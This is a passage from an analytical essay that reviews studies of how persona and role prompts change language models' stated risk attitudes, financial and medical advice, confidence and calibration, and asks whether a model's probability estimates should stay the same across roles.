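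| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

A model that scores low after being told it is risk-averse has followed the instruction. The wealth personas are more informative because they don't mention an attitude, but a poorer person is less able to absorb a loss, so a lower score may be sensible. None of the five questions concerns how likely a loss is, and two cover investment knowledge and products owned, which would lower an inexperienced persona's score even if its attitude were the same.

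*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) used the 13-question Grable–Lytton scale, on which 18 points or fewer count as low risk tolerance and 33 or more as high. In one question, a game show contestant chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Because the question states the odds, a persona that changes the model's answer has probably changed its attitude to risk rather than its estimate of the risk.

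The study tested six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with five wordings for each type of prompt. The cautious personas included a retiree on a fixed income, and the aggressive ones included a venture capitalist looking for "the next 100x investment".

| Model | Cautious | No persona | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
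| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The personas had the largest effects on the two Instruct models, which were trained to follow instructions. But prompts could not set a precise attitude to risk. When Wang and colleagues also showed models up to 40 choices generated from a chosen utility function, the models became no better at making the choices that function implied.

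Further training did change the models' attitude to risk. The model trained on the most risk-seeking utility function reported the greatest willingness to take financial risks, and it also rated risky activities as less risky than the other models did. Those ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7 and aren't probabilities, and the cause was training instead of a persona. Still, attitude to risk and perceived danger can evidently change together in a language model, so a bold persona may also change the model's risk estimates.

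### Four hundred invented investors

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether a model can infer a person's attitude to risk from a biography. They generated 400 personas, half men and half women, and gave them to Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. In one task, the model classified the person's attitude to risk. In the other two, it played the person. It divided $10 between an S&P 500 fund and US government bonds, with their past returns in the prompt, and it chose between gambles and sure sums of money.

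From those choices, the researchers estimated the parameters of prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{for gains}\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{for losses}\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the extra weight of losses. A commonly used value for people is 2.25, which makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The results for the Llama model were:

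| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-loving | 44% | 4% |
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% |
| Amount put into the S&P 500 fund | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| Weight of losses, $\lambda$ | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Liu and colleagues note that the classifications match research finding that women are more risk-averse on average. But a model that puts 94.5% of women into one category has mostly applied a stereotype, and an adviser who did this would misjudge many clients. The gender difference was much smaller when the model had to invest, and it nearly disappeared in the gambles.

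The gambles may have hidden the personas' effects because the prompts gave the expected value, as the researchers' example prompt does. OLMo's parameters were all close to 1, which is what we would see if it accepted any sure sum above the expected value, whatever its persona. Either way, a persona that a model calls risk-averse doesn't necessarily choose like a risk-averse person.

### Thirty-seven rounds at a slot machine

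In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. A winning bet paid double. Bets won 50% of the time on one machine and 35% on another. On the third, the chance of winning began at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model wasn't given these odds. It could stop at any time, and each session lasted at most 50 rounds. The study ran 150 sessions for each persona.

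| Persona | Starting money | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average "risk score" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 63.4 |

The rich player usually stopped at once and placed only 16 bets across all 150 sessions. The poor player's median session ran to the limit. Prospect theory holds that people who feel they are losing tend to gamble, and Dubedy interprets the result as this pattern emerging without instruction. But the prompts told the rich player to avoid risk and the poor one to take it. In the Schwab questionnaire, where the wealth personas were given no goals, GPT-4o's risk tolerance was much lower for the poorer persona. The models and tasks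 differ, but the contrast suggests that the poor player's goals influenced its betting more than its poverty did.

The risk score is a number from 0 to 100 that GPT-4.1 output each round. Dubedy doesn't define it further, and sometimes treats it as the model's perception of risk and sometimes as its appetite for risk. It could also measure how dangerous the bet was for that particular player. The poor player bet an average of 13.5% of its starting money, while the rich player usually bet nothing, so a higher score for the poor player could be accurate.

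The poor player's score is less likely to be an estimate of the machine's odds, because it had almost no correlation with the round number (0.03), even though each session gave the model up to 50 results to learn from. GPT-4.1 never had to state a probability of winning. The closest measure was a fairness score, which averaged 60 for the 50% machine and 54 for the 35% machine. Dubedy reports that score by machine and by whether the model played or stopped, but not by persona. The experiment therefore shows a large change in play, but not whether the personas changed the estimated odds. Even answers to a direct question about the odds would have been hard to compare, because a player who stops after one round has seen far less evidence than one who stays for 50.

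### Lenders and analysts

In nearly all of these experiments, the model played the person whose money was at stake. When an adviser is involved, the client's attitude to risk, rather than the adviser's, should determine how much risk the client takes. Far fewer experiments test professional roles, and there seem to be no studies of how playing an auditor affects a model's estimates of fraud, or how playing an adviser affects the returns it expects.

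*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) compared a borrower persona with a credit expert persona, using GPT-3.5 and 10,000 real loans from the online lender LendingClub. The model predicted whether each loan would end in default, meaning the lender wrote it off. Of the 10,000 loans, 12.3% ended in default.

| Prompt | Loans predicted to default | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower predicting "your repayment" | 1.7% | 0.505 |
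| Expert in credit risk | 36.1% | 0.546 |
| Expert, with the lender's average figures | 27.6% | 0.553 |

The borrower's predictions were barely better than chance at ranking loans, as measured by AUC (also called AUROC), and the expert's were only a little better. The role mostly changed how often the model predicted default.

These percentages are shares of yes-or-no verdicts, not average probabilities. If every loan had a 12.3% chance of default, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who named the more likely outcome would predict no defaults, so the borrower's 1.7% is not clear evidence of optimism. The expert's 36.1% is harder to reconcile with good calibration. If the model predicts default only when it thinks default is more likely than not, its average probability of default must be at least 18% (half of 36.1%), well above the true rate. The alternative is that the expert role lowered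 the threshold for predicting default, as a lender who fears bad loans might. Supplying the lender's average figures, which included the overall default rate, removed only part of the excess.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the borrower prompt also changed the wording of the question. A better test would ask for probabilities and change only the role. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) has a suitable prompt that begins "You are a loan-risk analyst" and asks the model to choose one of seven answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A researcher could replace the prompt's first sentence, ask for a numerical probability instead, and compare the answers with the loans' outcomes.

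The largest recent test, *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), concerns investment analysis. It gave twelve open models excerpts from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by large American companies. The models scored each company from −1 (bad prospects) to +1 (good prospects), once for the evidence alone and once with advice for the user in mind. The instructions stated that the evidence score must not depend on any persona, but it did. The table shows how far three roles moved this score from a neutral analyst's when every role read the same excerpts.

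| Model | Short seller | Risk manager | Long-only investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.72 | −0.57 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.43 | −0.29 | +0.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.33 | −0.49 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.20 | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| gemma-4-31B | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

A short seller profits when a share price falls, and a long-only investor profits when it rises. The shifts were somewhat larger when the role also influenced which excerpts the model received, but on average 69% of the effect remained with identical excerpts, so most of the shift came from the models judging the same text differently. The models' stated confidence stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 in every role, so a user could not tell from it that another role would have led to a different score.

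The prompts named a profession and also told the model what to look for. The short seller was to "probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", and the long-only investor was to lean toward strengths. The models had to reconcile these instructions with another to be neutral, and we don't know what effect "You are a short seller" would have had alone. When the model remained a neutral analyst and the prompt described the user as someone who worries about large losses, the effect was 51% to 87% smaller than with the short seller persona, depending on the model. Part of this difference may come from the wording, since the user's description was milder than the short seller's.

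Like most severity grades, these scores can't be checked against an outcome, so the shifts aren't strictly calibration errors. Asaad and colleagues did check whether the scores ranked companies usefully. Over the following year, the 20% of companies that the short seller scored highest outperformed the 20% it scored lowest by 2.7 percentage points, close to the average of 3.0 across the nine roles. The difference for the risk manager was only 0.1 points. The short seller's ranking therefore remained useful despite its lower scores, but the risk manager's seems not to have. However, the reports date from 2013 to 2024, so the models may have learned in training how some of these companies performed.

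### Advice that depends on who asks

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that personas affect models' advice much more than their knowledge. The study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus with personas based on sex, ethnicity and migration status. On MMLU questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were statistically significant, and 2 remained so after a correction for the number of tests. When the models recommended an opening salary demand for a job in Denver, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. Women often received lower figures than men, and refugees lower figures than expatriates.

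But the exam prompt assigned the persona to the model ("You are a female"), while the salary question assigned it to the user ("I am a female"), so the contrast doesn't show that a role assigned to the model would change salary advice. The advice is still troubling, since a woman who follows it may ask for less money for the same job. Its cause is unclear because the models gave only a dollar amount, which may reflect an estimate that employers pay women less or advice that women take less risk in the negotiation. Asking separately what the job pays would help distinguish these explanations.

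Newer models also respond to the user's sex. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about a thousand Americans write requests for financial advice, and randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex. GPT-5.2 recommended that men hold more in diversified share funds than women. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label. The study's main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The label may have led the model to guess that women dislike risk, as Llama3-8B did with the invented investors. That would be a mistake about the client's attitude, and would not require the model to have different beliefs about the stock market.

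Financial rules require an adviser to consider a client's capacity to bear losses as well as their willingness to take risk, so following the client's stated attitude isn't enough. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) told four language models that they were each "an experienced financial advisor" and had them build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction. For the share of money in stocks, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the total contribution in GPT-4o, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini and 55% in GPT-5.4. Income contributed very little.

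Suppose two clients both call themselves aggressive investors, but one is saving for retirement in 30 years and the other needs the money for a house next year. An adviser who relies on the stated attitude would give them nearly the same portfolio. The newer models relied on it less. For cash holdings, GPT-5.4 gave the most weight to the client's liquid assets, which bear directly on capacity for risk. There is no agreed correct weight for each detail. Ross and Lo also kept the adviser role the same throughout, so their study can't show whether the role caused the models to neglect clients' circumstances.

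### Role-play, faulty advice and miscalibration

An invented example shows how to classify a change when a model reports both an estimate and a recommendation. A client with a moderate attitude to risk wants to invest for a year, and stocks lose money in 30% of comparable years.

| What the model plays | Stated chance that stocks lose money | Share of money in stocks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
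| Adviser with no added temperament | 30% | 50% | – |
| A cautious client | 30% | 25% | The client's attitude, as instructed: faithful role-play |
| Bold adviser | 30% | 80% | The advice, though the client is the same: faulty advice |
| Cautious adviser | 50% | 25% | The estimate: miscalibration |

The questionnaires and the stated-odds gambles mostly measure attitude to risk. Salary advice that varies with sex is faulty whatever the model's estimate of the odds, and so are portfolios that ignore a client's capacity for loss. The credit expert's excess of predicted defaults comes closest to miscalibration, but confirming it would require stated probabilities. The evidence scores are at least inconsistent, because the instructions called for a single neutral reading and the scores differed by role.

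The cautious adviser in the table also shows why a recommendation alone can mislead. Putting 25% in stocks might be reasonable if the chance of a loss were 50%, but a reviewer who saw only the portfolio might blame the adviser's attitude to risk and tell it to be bolder. That could bring the portfolio back to 50% in stocks and still leave the client with a false estimate of the risk.

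## Whether the role changes the model's estimate or only its report

When a role makes a model send more patients to hospital or state more confidence, it may have changed the model's judgment of the case or only how the model reports that judgment. The remedy for a model that overestimates how common strokes are is to supply a base rate, while the remedy for one that is playing a worried doctor is to change the instruction.

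### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model recommends a routine appointment for a patient when it has no role, and emergency care when it is an emergency physician. The role may have served as a clue to the setting, so that the model starts from a higher base rate of strokes. If $b$ is the base rate and $L$ is how many times more common the patient's symptoms are among people with a stroke than among people without one, Bayes' rule gives the probability $p$ of a stroke:

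$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times L$$

The table shows what happens if the role raises the assumed base rate from 10% to 30%.

| Strength of the symptoms, $L$ | Estimate at a 10% base rate | Estimate at a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (they point away from a stroke) | 4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 56% |
| 27 | 75% | 92% |

The odds rise by the same factor, about 3.9, in every row, although the change in percentage points varies a lot.

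The role may instead leave the estimate unchanged and lower the threshold for sending a patient to hospital. The model may also be imitating an emergency physician. Its training text includes a lot of writing by and about emergency physicians, so it may write what one would typically write, regardless of its own assessment of the symptoms. Or the change may be prompt noise, meaning that the profession is irrelevant and any extra sentence would have changed the answer.

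More than one explanation can be true of the same model, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Different setting | The effect disappears once the prompt states where the patient is and how common strokes are there |
| Different threshold | The stated probability is the same under both roles, and the advice converges once the prompt states how much worse a missed stroke is than a needless referral |
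| Imitation | The effect survives both of those additions and matches the habits of real people in the profession, including their mistakes |
| Prompt noise | An irrelevant sentence has as large an effect, and two wordings of one role differ as much as two roles do |

The triage experiment tested only part of the last prediction, by including "Helpful Assistant" as a comparison. Its prompt instructed the models not to speculate beyond the information provided, which might discourage them from guessing the setting. But it included neither a base rate nor any indication of how bad each of the two mistakes would be.

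### The letter a model writes and the letter it favours

Abdullahi and colleagues tried to find where in the model the effect arises. For each patient, they recorded the letter the model wrote (A, B or C) and the letter with the highest token probability. They call the share of cases in which the two match the consistency rate. They interpret a drop in this rate as a sign that the role acts late, while the model is producing its text. If the rate holds steady, they infer that the role has changed the model's underlying preference.

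The results differed between models. On suspected strokes, the medical roles raised consistency by about 4 percentage points in HuatuoGPT-72B but had mixed or neutral effects in the other models. The drop of about 20 points on routine cases occurred in some of the smaller models.

These numbers can't show whether a role changed a preference, because the role was in the prompt for both letters. Take a patient for whom the model both favours and writes B, routine care, when it has no role. There are four ways the role could affect the letters if the only alternative is C, emergency care:

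| Favoured letter under the role | Written letter under the role | Do they match? | What the role changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Yes | Neither |
| C | C | Yes | Both |
| B | C | No | Only the written letter |
| C | B | No | Only the favoured letter |

A high consistency rate fits either of the first two rows, and a low rate fits either of the last two. To tell which row in a pair applies, a researcher would have to compare each letter with the corresponding letter from the run without a role.

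Written reasoning makes the consistency rate even harder to interpret. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next token, so a model that replied immediately with a single letter would almost always write the letter it gave the highest probability. Most mismatches must therefore come from text that precedes the letter. The four HuatuoGPT models reason in writing before they answer, and researchers using this method usually measure the token probabilities before the reasoning starts. If that happened here, a mismatch may simply mean that the reasoning changed the model's answer. A role that lengthened the reasoning could lower consistency even if the model always reported its final judgment faithfully.

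### Token probability also depends on the prompt

Kim and Kang's experiment is strong evidence against treating token probability as the model's real estimate and its written answer as role-play. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence and of token probability, and the gap between the two. When they measured token probability after the bare question, the average size of the gap was 0.304. When they measured token probability after the prompt that had produced the answer, the gap changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its original size.

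Neither prompt gave better-calibrated token probabilities in general. The average token probability was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The original prompt therefore gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none where it got fewer than half right.

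The prompt also changed which answers looked most reliable. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the longer prompt did more than scale all the probabilities up. Changing the instruction shifted the gap in ECE by 0.175, while moving the word "Answer:" into the model's reply shifted it by 0.031 on average.

A likely reason is that token probability measures how likely the model is to write those exact words at that point. This probability depends on the model's estimate of whether the answer is true, but also on whether the prompt calls for two words or a full paragraph. A role can also change the expected form of an answer, since a physician might open with a question or a warning.

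The problem is smaller when the answer is one letter, as in the triage test. In that format, the gap in ECE changed by 0.057 or less in four of the five models, although it changed by 0.148 and 0.343 in Qwen3.5-9B. Token probabilities over fixed letters are therefore a safer measure than those over free text. But Kim and Kang conclude that "no context is a neutral token baseline". This applies to roles as well, since a prompt without a role gives the default assistant's probability rather than a role-free belief.

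### Where stated confidence comes from

A model's stated confidence reflects more than token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model's activations at the line break after its answer. These activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. A role could therefore change these activations without changing the token probabilities.

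Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced excessive confidence to specific parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the correct one and changed nothing else. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and looked for the components responsible for the difference.

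A small network of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74% to 79% of that preference. Many of the same components were in the network for all three question sets. They responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct.

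Editing ten of these components while the model rated its confidence greatly improved calibration on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | ECE before | Lowest ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.495 | 0.161 |

The Llama result is less impressive than its ECE suggests. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The edit may therefore have made Llama's stated confidence uniformly low without making it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On MMLU the best reductions in ECE were smaller, about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

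Zhao and colleagues did not test professional roles. But if a few components can raise confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct, a role could act through them and change a model's stated confidence without changing the knowledge it draws on. This would fit the personality experiment, in which models rated grades they had already given. It fits the expert and layman results of Xu and colleagues less well, because their method asked for a confidence estimate before the model answered. A researcher could test this idea by measuring whether an expert role makes these components more active without changing how the components that retrieve facts behave.

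### Confidence in one's own answers

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave models the same answer to a multiple-choice question either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They did this with each of the four options, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer attributed to it.

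| How the model expressed confidence | Six open models: extra confidence in "own" answer | GPT-5.2: extra confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The open models were from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198% to 315% for the model's "own" answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. Part of the difference in stated percentages may come from wording, because the question referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

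This study did not test professional roles either, but it suggests one way they could work. People expect experts to stand by what they have said, so an expert role might add confidence only to answers that the model treats as its own. An experiment could test this by presenting the same answer as the model's own and as a user's, with and without the role. If the role raised confidence only in the model's own answer, it would have changed how firmly the model defends its answers rather than how it assesses them. If the role changed the assessment itself, the model would also rate the user's answer differently.

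### Playing a character without believing it

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for changes in belief more directly. They used truth probes, simple classifiers that score a statement as more or less true based on a model's activations. They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

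A system prompt made Llama identify itself as the character in every test but changed the model's internal representation of truth very little. Further training on 300 answers in character had the same effects. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, this training raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama. When the researchers challenged the trained model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time.

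Other kinds of training can produce larger changes. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama, this raised the probe scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims in 56% of the challenges. So the probes can detect a change in what a model represents as true, and role prompts mostly didn't produce one.

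For all 15 characters, the prompts did lower the probe's scores for false statements in general, but they lowered them less for statements the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

These results favour imitation for settled facts, but it is less clear that they extend to risk. The claim that the Earth orbits the Sun appears countless times in a model's training data, so a sentence assigning it the role of Aristotle is unlikely to change its estimate. Its estimate that a particular patient has had a stroke has no such support and may be much easier to change. The role of emergency physician is also a plausible clue about how ill the patients are, whereas the role of Aristotle provides no evidence about astronomy.

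Imitation also fits how roles change the style of a reply. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), expert roles changed a model's behaviour more reliably than they improved its capability. Replies became longer and more specialised, with more cautious language and more structured recommendations, but also less clear and direct. A reader could easily take the cautious language for a higher estimate of risk.

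### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

If models imitate professionals, they may reproduce the professionals' errors. Human experts sometimes change their assessments of risk depending on the role they are given. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. The researchers led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All the experts scored the same offenders, and Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, confirm that they assigned the sides at random.

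The experts were trained on the two standard instruments they used, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99. Each met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent their side. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average in all three main cases. A score of 30 is the usual danger mark. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. They would expect less than 3% from ordinary measurement error. The effect was smaller on the Static-99. Across both instruments, the gap between the two groups' averages reached 0.85 standard deviations.

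Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, points out that the experiment varied only the side the experts worked for. In real trials, experts also choose whom to work for. Of the 206 forensic psychologists Neal surveyed about death penalty cases, 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none the reverse. Those 18 tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. Whatever the cause, if prosecution experts usually write of greater danger, a language model could learn that pattern from text and repeat it when playing one, even though it has no financial incentive.

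The side an expert works for can also affect the report more than the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 study by Caroline Chevalier and colleagues, which found signs of partisanship in how evaluators reported and interpreted scores on a revised version of the Static-99. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes a recent experiment in which the side had no significant effect on how credible mock experts rated a witness statement. But those working for the defence focused more on evidence against the statement than those working for the prosecution. A role may likewise change which symptoms a model mentions without changing its final probability.

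The human experiment leaves open whether the experts' beliefs changed or only their scores. Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts often knew about this bias in general but had a "blind spot" about their own, so many probably believed the scores they gave. The experiment does show that accurate imitation can conflict with accurate risk assessment, because a model that perfectly imitated both groups would give the same offender two different scores.

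### Names and favourite colours

If an irrelevant sentence would have changed the model's answers in the same way as a role, the role's effect needs no psychological explanation. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to prompts for nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These sentences told the model, for example, that its name was Gustavo or Fatima, or that its favourite colour was green. Across 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the largest drop in accuracy was almost 30 percentage points. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the drop.

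That figure overstates the effect of a typical irrelevant detail, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each model on the worst of twelve names or six colours. If twelve names had random effects with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst would average about 5 points below the mean. Even so, irrelevant details had significant effects in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. Llama-3.1-70B was among the most sensitive models, and larger models were not reliably less sensitive.

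The emergency roles changed triage accuracy by up to 20 points, but a change of that size could still be prompt noise. Both the physician and nurse roles made models recommend emergency care more often, which is better evidence of a role effect because noise gives no reason for them to shift in the same direction. However, the researchers tested only one control sentence, "Helpful Assistant", out of the many irrelevant sentences they could have tried.

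Stated confidence may be less noisy than accuracy. In the rewording tests of *Calibration Is Not Enough*, it was sensitive mainly to the wording of the request for confidence, which adding a role sentence doesn't change.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models high or low levels of five personality traits by changing the activity of selected neurons. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personalities lowered average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion. Differences in wording can't explain this, because each model read exactly the same text with every personality. But all ten personalities also improved instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. It would be odd for opposite personalities to have the same strengths and weaknesses,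 so some of the change is probably a side effect of disturbing the neurons.

The difference between the high and low versions of a trait is a better measure of the character's own effect. It averaged about 12 points for openness and for extraversion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not find that larger models were less affected when irrelevant sentences were added to the prompt. A larger model may therefore be little affected by an edited personality but still perform worse when the prompt mentions an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour.

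## Whether calibration should stay the same under every role

We could know exactly how an emergency physician role raises a model's estimate of a patient's risk without knowing whether it should. The answer depends on what information the role gives the model and what the reader takes the estimate to mean. Many people would say the role obviously shouldn't change the estimate, because the patient is the same, but that view relies on assumptions about both.

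### The argument for invariance

The argument that a role should leave a probability alone has three premises:

1. A probability answers to outcomes: of the cases given 30%, about 30% should occur.
2. Assigning a role to the model changes no fact of the case.
3. The reader will act on the number as an estimate of the world.

It follows that changing only the role should not change the number. We can call this strict invariance. If $Y$ is the outcome, $x$ the case and $r$ the role, it requires that

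$$P(Y\mid x,r)=P(Y\mid x)\quad\text{for every role } r$$

Hardly anyone disputes that probabilities should be judged against outcomes, but a model can be equally well calibrated under every role and still give different probabilities. In the example with 200 alerts, the flat role and the sorting role were both perfectly calibrated but disagreed about every alert.

The argument that a calibrated model should give the same estimate in both roles also assumes that it has the same information in both. The login's country and time are in the record whichever role the model plays. If the model uses them in one role and ignores them in another, some users get a worse estimate than it could have given. A disagreement between roles therefore shows that something is wrong, but not which role is at fault. If an expert role makes the model notice an important detail it otherwise missed, the estimate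 without the role was the worse one.

Some philosophers, called permissivists, think the same evidence can justify more than one probability, because reasonable people can start from different assumptions. On this view, a model's risk estimates might justifiably differ between roles. Roger White (2005) argues against permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness*. If the evidence allowed either of two opinions, he says, taking a pill that produced one of them at random would be as good as studying the evidence, which seems absurd. A job title that adds no evidence is rather like that pill. A permissivist can answer that people should stick to their own starting assumptions, but that doesn't justify the estimates of a model whose assumptions change whenever a developer edits one sentence of its prompt.

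### When the role is evidence

An assigned role can suggest facts about a case, such as whether the patient is in an emergency department or a family practice, even though it doesn't change them.

Suppose a patient has findings that are four times as likely in an emergency as otherwise. We apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior odds of an emergency in the patient's setting by four.

| Setting | Base rate | Odds before the findings | Odds after | Probability of an emergency |
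|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 60% | 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| Family practice | 3% | 0.031 | 0.124 | 11% |

A model that reports 86% in one role and 11% in the other could be perfectly calibrated in both settings. Strict invariance would require it to report the same number in both. If each setting supplied half the patients, the combined base rate would be 31.5% and the best single number would be 65%. That number would be calibrated across all patients, but it would be too low for the emergency department and almost six times too high for the family practice.

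The natural reply is to weaken the rule. Conditional invariance says that once the prompt states the setting $s$, the role should add nothing:

$$P(Y\mid x,s,r)=P(Y\mid x,s)$$

Under this rule, the model may treat its role as a clue to the setting when the prompt doesn't state one. But if the prompt says the patient is at a family practice where 3% of patients are emergencies, the model should report 11% whether it is playing an emergency physician or a family doctor.

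The role's reliability as a clue depends on why the developer chose it. A company that runs a telephone advice line might choose "emergency physician" because it sounds authoritative, although most of its callers have minor complaints. Even though the model's inference from the role would be reasonable, it would then report an 86% chance of an emergency for callers whose real chance is 11%.

A base rate alone isn't always enough to describe the setting, either. Every patient in a chest-pain clinic has chest pain, so the symptom doesn't help distinguish emergencies from other cases there. If a nurse sent patients to the emergency department because of the findings in our example, the 60% base rate already reflects those findings. Multiplying the odds by four again would turn a correct 60% into 86%. The prompt therefore needs to include how patients were selected as well as the setting.

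The prompt also has to define the outcome. An emergency physician might use "emergency" to mean that the patient needs treatment within the hour, while a family doctor might mean that the patient needs an appointment today. A security analyst might count an employee who knowingly breaks company policy as malicious, while an auditor might classify that case differently. If the prompt doesn't define the word, the model's probabilities can differ between roles because they refer to different outcomes.

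Stating the setting in the prompt, as described earlier, tests whether the model is using its role as evidence about that setting. No prompt describes a setting completely, so a developer can always claim that the model is treating the role as a clue about something unstated. But if an emergency role still adds 20 points after the prompt has given the base rate, how patients arrive and the definition of an emergency, that explanation is hard to believe.

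### Whose estimate is it?

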